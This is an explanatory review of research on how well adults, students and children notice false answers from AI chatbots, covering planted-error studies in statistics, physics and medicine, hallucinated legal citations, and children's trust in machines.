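*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* found a few such traces. When ChatGPT had misunderstood a question, its answer more often contained irrelevant material. Its answers to popular questions were wordier than its answers to unpopular ones, but they were also more often correct (55% versus 42%). The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had more information on popular topics, which would explain both differences. If so, how many people have written about a topic is a better guide to whether an answer is correct than the answer's length.

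Vagueness is also an unreliable sign of a false answer. Some invented answers are vague, but the three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai were exact dates, and Illingworth's 27% was more precise than anything in his paper. Many true answers are vague because the evidence is. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, models were often highly certain when they misstated facts they could otherwise get right, so they had little uncertainty to express.

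An explicit hedge is more useful. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give more nuanced estimates of their confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond when a model says "I am not sure". A hedged answer is therefore worth checking. But the lack of a hedge is very weak evidence that an answer is true, because most hallucinations aren't hedged either.

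The most promising sign of a guessed answer is that it may change when the reader asks again, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did. The reader has to ask in a new conversation, because otherwise the first answer is part of the prompt and the model is likely to repeat it.

Suppose a reader asks a model 100 questions twice each, and 4 of the first answers are false. Suppose also that true answers stay the same 95% of the time and false ones 68% of the time, which is the share of confident errors that models kept repeating in the study by Huang and colleagues. About 6 answers will then change, and roughly 1 in 5 of those was false to begin with. That is about five times the usual rate, so a changed answer is well worth looking up. Of the 94 answers that stay the same, 2.9% are false, compared with 4% of all the first answers. A repeated answer is therefore only slightly safer than an answer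 to a question asked once, and most of the false answers are among those that didn't change.

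## How much does knowing the subject help?

People usually check an answer against what they already know and look further only if the two clash. This saves time, since nobody can look up everything they read. It works well for someone who knows the subject but can fail completely for a novice.

Suppose a statistics chatbot writes, "When a few people in a company earn enormous salaries, the median salary is higher than the mean." This is backwards, because enormous salaries pull up the mean and barely affect the median. A reader who has learned this will notice the mistake. One who has never compared the two averages knows nothing that contradicts the sentence, and one who has mixed them up will think it confirms what she already believes.

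| What the reader already believes | If the chatbot is right | If the chatbot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | No clash, so she accepts the answer | A clash, so she looks further |
| Nothing either way | No clash, so she accepts the answer | No clash, so she accepts the answer |
| The same mistake as the chatbot's | A clash, so she looks further | No clash, so she accepts the answer |

The middle row describes a novice who accepts every answer. Her detection rate is therefore zero, but she may well feel that she has been checking, because an answer she can't fault feels much like one she knows to be right. To tell them apart, she would have to ask whether she knows enough to judge the answer, which takes metacognition.

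This check also works only on answers the reader knows something about. If 10 of a chatbot's answers are false and she knows something relevant about 2 of them, she will catch at most 2 this way, however carefully she reads.

### A statistics course with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested 177 college students and adult learners in a setting close to an ordinary online course. The participants studied introductory statistics by working through practice problems, and could ask a chatbot for help whenever they liked. The researchers had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topic.

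Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the lead author's university, describes conditions that should have made the errors fairly easy to catch. Participants could use an online textbook and search engines. Each chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers told participants to report any they noticed. Participants earned a small bonus for doing so.

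Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. On average, learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, in which case 15% is too low. The practice scores suggest that this was uncommon, because someone who spots an error and looks up the right answer shouldn't lose half her marks. The 15% also doesn't show how often learners reported correct replies as errors. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that learners were not assigned to groups entirely at random, and the researchers relied on statistical modelling to estimate the effect of the errors. A gap of 30 points or more is still hard to attribute to differences between the groups.

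The undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their ability to succeed. This is perhaps because learners who followed the chatbot's explanations and kept getting the problems wrong concluded that they were bad at statistics.

Surveys and interviews gave two main reasons why people missed the errors. One was the check against prior knowledge. As the lead author, Tiffany Li, told Stevens News, participants who saw no conflict between the chatbot and what they knew "felt there was no need to check". The other was a feeling that the chatbot knew better, which was strongest among people new to the topic. Such a learner may notice a clash and settle it in the chatbot's favour. With a chatbot that is usually right, this is a reasonable policy for a novice, but it fails whenever the chatbot is the one that is wrong. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly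 reported its errors more often. (A follow-up by the same team, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, lists cognitive overload as a further reason.)

The errors affected some people more than others. People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report them. People with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in their practice scores, and so did women.

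Prior knowledge therefore appears to have protected learners' scores, but not to have made them report more errors. This may be because a learner who already knows how to solve a problem can get it right without relying on the chatbot or noticing its mistake. The results for women and for non-native speakers are harder to interpret. Dividing 177 people in several ways leaves small groups, and these results need repeating before anyone relies on them heavily.

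### Physics students on familiar and unfamiliar questions

An older study had the same students judge answers on topics they knew well and on one they didn't. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) gave 102 first- and second-year students at the University of Göttingen three questions about mechanics. Most of the students had seen the question on rolling motion, with its solution, a few weeks earlier. The question on waves applied something they had recently learned, and the one on fluids required combining several ideas in a new situation.

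Each question came with four answers. ChatGPT had written three of them, each wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written the fourth, which was correct. The students believed ChatGPT had written all four.

The fluids question was a well-known puzzle about why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle after someone stirs the water and takes out the spoon. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a second current that runs inwards along the bottom and carries the scraps to the middle. ChatGPT's most successful answer was that stirring pushes the scraps upwards, and that they then sink and settle in the middle because of "the natural balancing of the currents", a phrase that sounds like physics but explains nothing.

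On rolling motion and waves, the students rated the correct answer clearly above ChatGPT's. On the fluids question, they rated this wrong answer almost as highly as the right one. (The paper's abstract describes the two as "just as good", but its own analysis found a statistically significant difference in the ratings for accuracy. Only the ratings for language were indistinguishable.)

The students had also estimated how many points out of six they would score on each question in an exam. On the rolling motion and waves questions, those who expected more points saw a bigger difference in accuracy between the correct answer and ChatGPT's. On the fluids question, that difference was almost unrelated to the points they expected, perhaps because few of them knew much about the topic.

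This fits the idea that people recognise errors only where they have relevant knowledge, although one unfamiliar question isn't enough to tell whether unfamiliarity or difficulty caused the result. It also seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people who rated their knowledge highly were no better at spotting errors. The results may differ because Steyvers's participants rated their knowledge of a whole topic, whereas the Göttingen students predicted their score on the specific question they were about to judge.

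Another early study shows that physics students can be novices when the problems are harder. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 27 students, most of them in physics or a related field, half an hour to solve four problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The students could use ChatGPT and mark each reply as good, neutral or bad. They marked 47% of the replies good, while physicists judged only about 22% correct.

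Krupp and colleagues report that the students recognised 91% of correct replies but also took 57% of incorrect ones to be correct. (These rates seem to leave out the replies that students marked neutral. With those included, the overall figures imply that students marked somewhat more than a third of the incorrect replies good.)

The students took about 62% of their final answers from ChatGPT. One said, "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it." They scored an average of 1.04 points out of 12. A comparison group of 12 students with a search engine did significantly better, but still averaged only 1.83. The researchers acknowledge that the problems may have been too hard for a realistic test. Even so, ChatGPT users who had done better on a physics test beforehand also tended to score higher on the problems.

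Both studies used early versions of ChatGPT, which made far more mistakes than today's models, so neither can be used to estimate how often students now get wrong answers.

### Trainee doctors and engineering students

Two newer studies asked people with relevant training to judge a model's answers one at a time, and got almost opposite results.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, tested 137 trainee general practitioners, aged about 26 on average, at four hospitals in China. The trainees judged GPT-4o's answers and explanations for general medicine exam questions. Half of what they saw was false. They took the test in groups so that nobody would look things up.

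The median trainee accepted 86% of the correct answers and 74% of the false ones. (The paper calls the 74% a "false alarm rate", which is easy to misread as the share of correct answers that trainees doubted.) Overall, the trainees' judgements were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They were least accurate on clinical cases, where they most needed to catch errors because GPT-4o was also least accurate there, with experts confirming only 44% of its answers.

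(The researchers excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". If that means perfect scores, including them would raise the average only to about 57%.)

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students at one university. Each student saw four multiple-choice physics problems with GPT-5.1's chosen answers and its brief reasons. Two of the four solutions were wrong. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%).

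The paper's counts show that the students were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, although its text says the reverse in places. They were good at catching errors but somewhat too suspicious. The suspicion may be specific to one problem, since 12 of the 16 wrongful rejections came from a single question on electricity and magnetism.

| | Trainee doctors | Engineering students |
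|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 26% | 92% |
| False rejection rate | 14% | 21% |
| Gap between the two | 12 points | 71 points |
| Share of all answers accepted | about 80% | 43% |
| False answers among those accepted | about 46% | 9% |

In both studies half the answers were false, so the bottom row would be 50% for someone who believed everything. The trainees hardly improved on that. Zhou and colleagues also report d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well people tell true answers from false ones. It converts the acceptance rates for true and false answers into positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other, so guessing scores zero. The trainees averaged 0.39. The same calculation on the engineering students' totals gives about 2.2.

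The most likely reason is that the questions matched the engineering students' knowledge better than the trainee doctors'. The students' problems came from standard tests of basic concepts, and all of them had studied mechanics, electricity and magnetism, or both. Many could probably work out the answer and compare it with GPT-5.1's. The trainee doctors had no reference books and were judging answers to an exam for more senior doctors. They knew far more medicine than the average person, but often not enough to contradict a particular answer.

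Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more frequently tended to make fewer correct judgements, with a correlation of −0.364 on a scale from −1 to 1. Students who were more confident that they could detect hallucinations also tended to do worse (−0.301), but that result was not statistically significant.

The first correlation doesn't show that heavy users fall for more hallucinations. The score counted correct judgements of all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct ones, so heavy users may have been wrong mainly by doubting correct answers. Students who find physics hard may also use AI more often, in which case weaker knowledge would explain both the AI use and the mistakes.

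The results from trainee doctors don't settle the question. Zhou and colleagues write that trainees who judged the answers more strictly tended to use AI more often. But their breakdown of the participants shows the opposite, since non-users made up 61% of the 18 strict judges and 32% of the lenient ones.

### Judging an answer and noticing an error

The engineering students caught 92% of false solutions, while the statistics learners reported about 15% of false replies. Part of this difference comes from knowledge, since the learners were still studying the topic, and part probably comes from the task.

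A student who is asked "Is this solution correct?" knows that it might not be. She also knows where to look and when, and has nothing else to do until she answers. A learner using a chatbot to work through practice problems is trying to solve them, so she needs a reason to suspect a reply before she will judge it, and checking takes time away from the problem. She may read past a false statement that she would recognize as false if someone asked her about it.

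Li and colleagues reduced this difference by asking for error reports and paying for them, yet most errors still went unreported. Learners would probably notice even fewer errors in ordinary study, where they have no report button or bonus.

Tests of judgement also contain far more errors than real lessons do. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors reviewed messages drafted by an AI tutor called LearnLM. They flagged factual errors in 5 of 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One of the five gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. The count includes only the errors the tutors noticed, but they knew the subject and their job was to check. A pupil who meets one error in several hundred messages has little reason to stay alert, and the earlier research on rare targets suggests that she might miss a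 larger share of the errors she sees.

Error rates can be higher for the learners who are least able to notice the errors. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 7% of AI-written feedback on statistics exams. By the paper's figures, about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right ones. A student who gets a question wrong relies on the feedback to explain why, and probably doesn't know enough to contradict it.

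Being asked to judge isn't enough, however. The trainee doctors had to judge every answer and still accepted three-quarters of the false ones. Knowing the subject may not be enough either, since the Radboud participants who passed the quiz rated an eloquent chatbot that made mistakes as highly as a curt one that didn't. People seem to need both the relevant knowledge and a reason to use it.

None of these studies varied people's knowledge separately from whether they were asked to judge the answers. A better experiment would give the same chatbot answers to people with the same measured knowledge, ask half of them to judge each answer, and let the other half simply learn from the answers.

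### Difficulty, sample and type of error

Other differences between the studies could account for some of the spread in results.

Difficulty is hard to separate from knowledge, because a question is difficult for people when it goes beyond what they know. But different questions can be hard for people and for models. Deutsch and Oca picked wrong solutions that GPT-5.1 gave consistently. The model attempted 20 basic mechanics questions 100 times each. It was right 76% of the time and never got three of the questions right. The researchers gave it the problems as screenshots, so some of its mistakes may have come from misreading a diagram that any student could read. Such errors are unusually easy for people to catch. The detection rate would probably be much lower for mistakes on questions that people also find hard.

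The samples differ as well. There were only 38 engineering students, and each judged only two wrong solutions, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the trainee doctors' 74% acceptance rate and the students' 8%. The students were also volunteers who had responded to flyers and emails, and people who feel sure of their physics may be more willing to take such a survey. A less self-selected group of students might have done noticeably worse.

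Some types of error are easier to detect than others. A learner can find an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation, but she can't check a definition that way. Some of the trainee doctors' false items were subtler still, pairing a correct answer with a faulty explanation.

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence from a randomised trial in which 252 learners worked on twelve maths problems. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. In a second group, half of the feedback contained errors, and in a third, all of it did. A fourth group received no feedback.

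Learners who scored higher on a test beforehand were better at recognizing incorrect feedback. This is some of the most direct evidence that knowledge helps, because the researchers measured what people knew instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge, and everyone worked on the same material.

However, prior knowledge made no detectable difference to how much people learned from the feedback. More surprisingly, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than learners who got no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder.

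This looks very different from the statistics course, where errors cut practice scores by half. The two results are compatible if learners noticed the errors in the maths trial but not in the statistics course. Learners soon stop trusting feedback that is wrong every time, but they can miss an occasional error among good explanations, which is the more realistic case for a chatbot. Consistent with this, the group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant improvement, although that could also be chance.

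### Lawyers who didn't look

In May 2025, a Utah appeals court dealt with a petition that cited *Royer v. Nelson*, a case that existed only in ChatGPT's output. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that an unlicensed law clerk had asked ChatGPT for help and that neither of the responsible lawyers reviewed the petition before filing it. The penalty was $1,000. The lawyers had the training to find the error, but it didn't help because they hadn't checked the document.

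The entry comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. On 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) had reported a total of 712 the previous winter. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). These figures don't show which group is more careless, because they don't include how many people in each group used AI.

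They also don't show that the problem is common. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database leaves out hallucinations that the courts missed. He told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, but he attributes this largely to better AI tools, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers have become more careful.

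Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a study of millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 that found no spike in invalid case citations. One reason the researchers offer is that humans are bad at citation too. The database is therefore poor evidence of how often legal training fails to protect against hallucinations, though it is good evidence that such failures happen.

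Invented citations get past lawyers partly for the same reason they get past novices. No lawyer knows every case, so an unfamiliar name such as *Royer v. Nelson* doesn't contradict anything they remember. Lawyers do know that citations need checking and where to check them, but that advantage is small for this kind of error, because anyone can look up whether a cited case exists with a free online tool that Hicks describes.

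Legal knowledge matters more when the case is real but doesn't support the claim. No lookup tool catches that, so somebody has to read the case and understand it. Specialist software doesn't remove that need. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering.

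Users may accept fluent answers uncritically when they lack either the expertise or the time to verify them, according to *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of research in medicine.

A Delaware lawyer failed to check his work even after his opponents had pointed out errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and invented legal claims. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and had not checked the citations. The replacement brief dropped the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly.

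## Are children and teenagers worse at spotting false answers?

Seven in ten American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to a 2026 survey of 1,017 teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Among teenagers who use AI, 63% get answers to their schoolwork from it. A quarter use the answer as it is, and 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves, which leaves any false statement in place. In *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens*, Laura Zimmermann, who led the survey, says that getting an answer before engaging with the work undermines learning. Getting the answer first also removes a way of catching errors, because a pupil who hasn't tried the problem has no answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's.

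The Pew Research Center found a lower figure, with 54% of 13- to 17-year-olds using chatbots for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Pew surveyed them in September and October 2025, according to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*. Use is growing quickly. Education Week (2026) cites surveys by the research organisation RAND showing that, between May and December 2025, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school.

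Attitudes are more mixed. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, found that 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a human, while 43% would trust it less. DIGIT reports that, in the same research, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI and few children questioned its accuracy.

EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries and interviewed 244 teenagers. It reports that younger children and those with weaker digital skills may be more inclined to trust AI, while those with stronger skills described checking its answers against other sources. Some participants considered AI more reliable than Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia articles list their sources and many chatbot answers don't.

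These surveys don't show whether young people notice false answers. A teenager who trusts AI-written articles as much as human-written ones may be suspicious of both.

### Learning whom to trust

Selective trust is psychologists' term for preferring sources that have been right before. In a typical experiment, one adult calls a ball a ball and another calls it a shoe. The adults then give different names to a gadget the child has never seen, and most four-year-olds adopt the name given by the adult who was right about the ball. Children treat machines similarly. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which three-year-olds preferred to learn from an accurate robot rather than an inaccurate one.

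This works because the child already knows what a ball is. A pupil who asks a chatbot what caused the First World War usually doesn't know the answer, so she can't count a mistake against the chatbot unless somebody points it out.

A chatbot's accurate answers on common topics can lead a child to trust it on obscure ones. If it has explained fractions and photosynthesis correctly a hundred times, she has good reason to trust it on other common school topics, but much less reason to trust it on the history of her village church, where it is more likely to invent details. Adults can make the same mistake, though they may be better at guessing which questions are obscure.

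Haber and colleagues tested whether 310 American children aged 4 to 6 would rather learn science from a voice assistant or a person. On a video call, an experimenter showed each child a picture of the voice assistant the child knew best, such as Alexa or Siri, next to a picture of "a child like you" in the first experiment or a teacher in the second. The children chose which of the two they would ask questions such as how fish breathe underwater. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each source and asked which one the child liked.

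The informative explanation was that fish take in water through their gills and absorb its oxygen into their blood. The circular explanation was that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land, which only restates the question.

Children preferred the assistant to both the peer and the teacher, and more of them endorsed its explanations. They tended to rate the assistant's explanations as good even when these were circular, but they were about as likely to rate the teacher's circular explanations "not very good" as good.

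The evidence is mixed on whether this reflects a lower standard for machines. In the second experiment, more children sided with the assistant over the whole series when its explanations were informative. Six-year-olds also leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did. Haber and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the assistant was a familiar device and the teacher was only a picture. The circular explanations also weren't false, so the study shows whom young children turn to and how little they may demand of an explanation, but it doesn't test whether they can detect an error.

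Slightly older children pay attention to the kind of machine they are dealing with. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) introduced 287 children aged 6 to 9 to robots that differed in appearance only by colour. The researchers said one robot could think and remember, another could feel emotions, and a third could feel hunger and pain. For factual questions, children trusted the thinking robot over the other two. Children began to make such distinctions between the ages of 7 and 8, and made them more strongly as they got older.

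This is a sensible way to choose a source, but it depends on the source being described accurately. A child who hears that a chatbot "knows everything" will reasonably trust its factual claims.

### Web pages with planted errors

Teenagers have to judge sources that nobody has described to them. *Trust issues* (Brown and Gummerum, 2025) compared 153 English pupils aged 11 to 16 with 222 people aged 16 to 20. Participants read pairs of web pages about octopus intelligence and antibiotic resistance. One page in each pair was accurate, and the other contained four spelling errors or four factual errors. Participants then answered four questions to which the two pages gave different answers.

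Someone choosing at random would take two of the four answers from the accurate page, on average. The older group took about 2.4 to 2.6 when the errors were factual, which was slightly but reliably better than chance. The younger group's scores didn't differ significantly from chance for either kind of error.

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone that some pages contained errors and asked them to click on any they could find. The ranges below cover two versions of the experiment, because half the participants had first practised judging whether headlines were true.

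| | Ages 11–16 | Ages 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors found, of 4 | 2.1–2.2 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Factual errors found, of 4 | 0.8–1.2 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Found no factual errors at all | 45–60% | 30–42% |

The younger group found fewer factual errors but more spelling errors, so careless reading can't be the whole explanation. Lack of knowledge seems to be at least part of the reason, since a 13-year-old can spell most of the words on such a page but may know nothing about antibiotic resistance.

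However, age wasn't the only difference between the groups. The younger pupils read simplified pages with some different errors, and the older group included students at the University of Warwick, who are probably better read than most people their age. Brown and Gummerum prefer a different explanation, that older teenagers are better at asking themselves "Do I know this?" They measured neither prior knowledge nor metacognition, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

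An earlier study that they describe, by Einav and colleagues, gives better evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough. Children aged 8 to 10 read printed web pages, some with factual errors, and could find most of the errors when asked. Yet even those who had identified the inaccurate page did not reliably prefer the other page's answers. They seem to have noticed individual mistakes without concluding that the page was a poor source. With only 48 children, however, the study could have missed a modest preference.

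By the early teens, noticing errors is linked to trusting accurate sources. In Brown and Gummerum's study, pupils who found more factual errors also relied more on the accurate page, with a correlation of 0.30 in the younger group and 0.25 in the older group.

Older teenagers are still poor judges of sources by the standards of professional fact-checkers. In a study published in 2021, the Digital Inquiry Group, which began at Stanford University, tested 3,446 American high-school students on real online material. About half thought an anonymous video was strong evidence of fraud in a US election, although it had been filmed in Russia. The students had internet access, but only three traced the video to its source. *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, by Wineburg and Ziv, gives the group's explanation that young people judge online content by how it looks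 and sounds. The group considers this habit an even bigger problem with AI.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), Solyst, Yang and colleagues gave 26 middle-school girls in the United States a guessing game with screenshots of five questions and ChatGPT's answers. The girls marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. Three of the answers were wrong, and the girls marked these as correct 59% of the time.

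The most convincing false answer was a set of numbered instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. It fooled 73% of the girls, one of whom said "it labels out the steps". About half thought a list of seven machine-learning papers was correct, partly because it gave dates and plausible titles.

The multiplication question is more revealing because the girls didn't need specialist knowledge to check it. ChatGPT multiplied 32,874 by 34,918, showed its working, and gave 1,147,010. The true product is 1,147,894,332, about a thousand times larger. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 already gives 900 million. Yet about half the girls marked the answer correct. One said it had followed "the process of normal multiplication", and another was shocked to learn of the mistake because she had thought a computer couldn't get a maths question wrong.

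On this question, 67% of the girls in one workshop accepted the answer, compared with 36% in the other. In the workshop with the lower rate, some girls noticed problems in the working and began to multiply the numbers themselves, and others followed their example. The girls were of similar age in both workshops, so the difference came from checking the arithmetic.

The study was small, and its 59% figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how well the girls could tell wrong answers from right ones.

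### Poor questions and poor answers

Pupils also have to notice when an answer is too vague to use. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested this with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, who used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important details and so tended to produce generic or incomplete answers.

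The 40 pupils who had received no special teaching accepted 67% of the poor prompts and 79% of the good ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question only 28% of the time. Clerc and colleagues also describe an earlier study using the same kind of task (Abdelghani and colleagues, 2025), in which middle-school pupils often struggled to challenge unsatisfactory answers and, on average, gave deep and accurate final explanations in only about half of the tasks.

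Both studies concern incomplete answers more than false ones. But incomplete answers should be easier to catch, since a pupil can compare them with the question. A pupil who doesn't notice that the chatbot has failed to answer her question is unlikely to notice a factual error such as a wrong date.

Teenagers who notice errors don't always blame the chatbot. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 152 teenagers in Shanghai and interviewed 15 of them, aged 16 to 19. Fourteen of the 15 had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references for essays. Few gave up on the chatbot, and many blamed the way they had used it and tried to write better prompts.

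The pupils were partly right to blame their prompts, because wording affects whether a model answers correctly. But selective trust works only if people count mistakes against the source. A pupil who blames her own prompt can see dozens of false answers without trusting the chatbot any less.

One of the teenagers said that after repeated wrong answers she opens a new chat and rephrases the question. This can reveal that the model was guessing, but not if she keeps whichever answer looks best.

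Teenagers may not be alone in blaming themselves. The adults in the statistics course with planted errors lost confidence in their own ability, which suggests that they did the same. In the Shanghai survey, age had no significant effect on trust in chatbots.

### Children who built their own chatbots

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 each design a chatbot, choosing its purpose, personality and rules, and how confident it should sound. The software sometimes rewrote the chatbots' replies to make them false, without notifying the learners. The learners also had lessons on hallucinations and looked for errors in one another's chatbots.

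The study doesn't report what share of the planted errors the learners caught, but a few learners described what they did. One middle-school student noticed that their chatbot was "hallucinating a lot" and added a rule telling it to double-check its information. The student thought this had helped a lot.

Adding a clear rule may have helped only because of how the software was designed. It planted errors only when it judged a chatbot's instructions to be vague or incoherent, and it stopped once they improved. The same rule might not help the student much with an ordinary chatbot, since Huang and colleagues found that cautionary prompts did little to remove confident errors.

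A high-school student noticed a false statement from a chatbot and corrected it. The chatbot rejected the correction when its confidence and assertiveness were set high but accepted it at medium settings, which the student saw as an improvement. However, a chatbot that accepts every correction will also accept wrong ones, so the student's method works only for someone who already knows the answer.

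The learners also had different ideas of what "trustworthy" means. Middle-school students deliberately designed 10 of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One of these students called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because each did what it was meant to do, although one was meant to give wrong answers. A teacher of the youngest group recalled pupils saying they couldn't trust a character from a class story because he had eaten a whole picnic.

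Surveys that ask children whether they "trust" AI may be measuring several things, because a child can trust a chatbot to be friendly or to follow its instructions without believing that its answers are true.

Primary- and middle-school students made their chatbots sound more confident than high-school students did, with averages of 2.68 and 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.29. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that younger students may take a confident tone as a sign of trustworthiness. But one middle-school student raised the confidence of a deliberately wrong chatbot so that it would sound sure even when it wasn't, which shows that this student understood a confident answer can be wrong. The researchers also warn that age alone can't explain the differences, because the age groups attended different programmes with different lessons and schedules.

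(The youngest pupils used a version in which a toy character talked to them. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes how teachers could make the toy state false facts, which the children then checked against a text they had read. With the text available, they didn't need to know the facts beforehand.)

Confident wording may also matter outside such workshops. The Digital Inquiry Group ran a pilot in which students used AI to search the internet and then evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. Writing in Education Week (2025), the group says the chatbot's confident tone is a likely reason students were swayed. A pilot is weak evidence. The group also says that adults are often taken in by an authoritative tone.

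### When children are the sceptics

Some research finds that children are harder to fool than adults, or at least less forgiving of errors. Flanagan and colleagues (2024, cited by Ozturk and colleagues) had children aged 4 to 7 and adults play a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner that gave correct answers first and then wrong ones. The older children trusted the partner less than the adults did, and became even more sceptical after its errors.

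This experiment is unusually direct evidence because it compares children with adults on the same task. But the partner reacted to its own mistakes, for example by apologising, so the players knew it had been wrong. The experiment shows that children can respond strongly to errors they know about, but with a chatbot they first have to notice the error.

Children can spot false answers when they know the subject. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or *Star Wars* readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes about them. Many of their parents would have missed the same mistakes. In the paper's own study, 21 children aged 6 to 11 compared an AI's solutions to coloured-grid puzzles with the correct ones. Even those who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw where the AI had gone wrong, because they could check its answer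 by eye.

Scepticism does not rise steadily with age. Ozturk and colleagues cite a review by Hoehl and colleagues, which concludes that older children are less likely to treat machines as people but more likely to trust the information machines provide. A teenager may be less swayed than a five-year-old by a chatbot's friendly manner but still believe its answers, having learned that computers are usually right.

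### How much of the difference is age?

Suppose a chatbot gives the same 100 false answers to a class of 12-year-olds and a group of adults. The pupils know enough to contradict 20 of the answers, and the adults know enough to contradict 40. The pupils use their knowledge half the time and the adults three-quarters of the time.

| | Could contradict | Use that knowledge | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
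| 12-year-olds | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Adults | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| 12-year-olds with the adults' knowledge | 40 | 50% | 20 |

The adults catch three times as many false answers. Their greater knowledge accounts for a factor of 2, and their greater readiness to use it accounts for a factor of 1.5. If both groups knew the same amount about the subject, the adults would catch only 1.5 times as many.

None of the studies above gave children and adults the same false chatbot answers while measuring what they knew. The girls in the guessing game accepted wrong answers in 59% of their judgements. Krupp and colleagues found that students with a background in physics wrongly believed nearly half of their ChatGPT-supported solutions were correct, and the trainee doctors accepted 74% of false medical answers. These figures depend too heavily on the questions to support a ranking by age, but they do show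 that high acceptance rates aren't limited to children.

The evidence for the first factor is fairly strong. *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024) observed high-school pupils who used ChatGPT in a physics lesson on sound. They knew little or nothing about waves, had few ways to challenge its answers, and mostly took them as true. The same happened to adults in the statistics course, but children more often know too little about a subject to challenge an answer.

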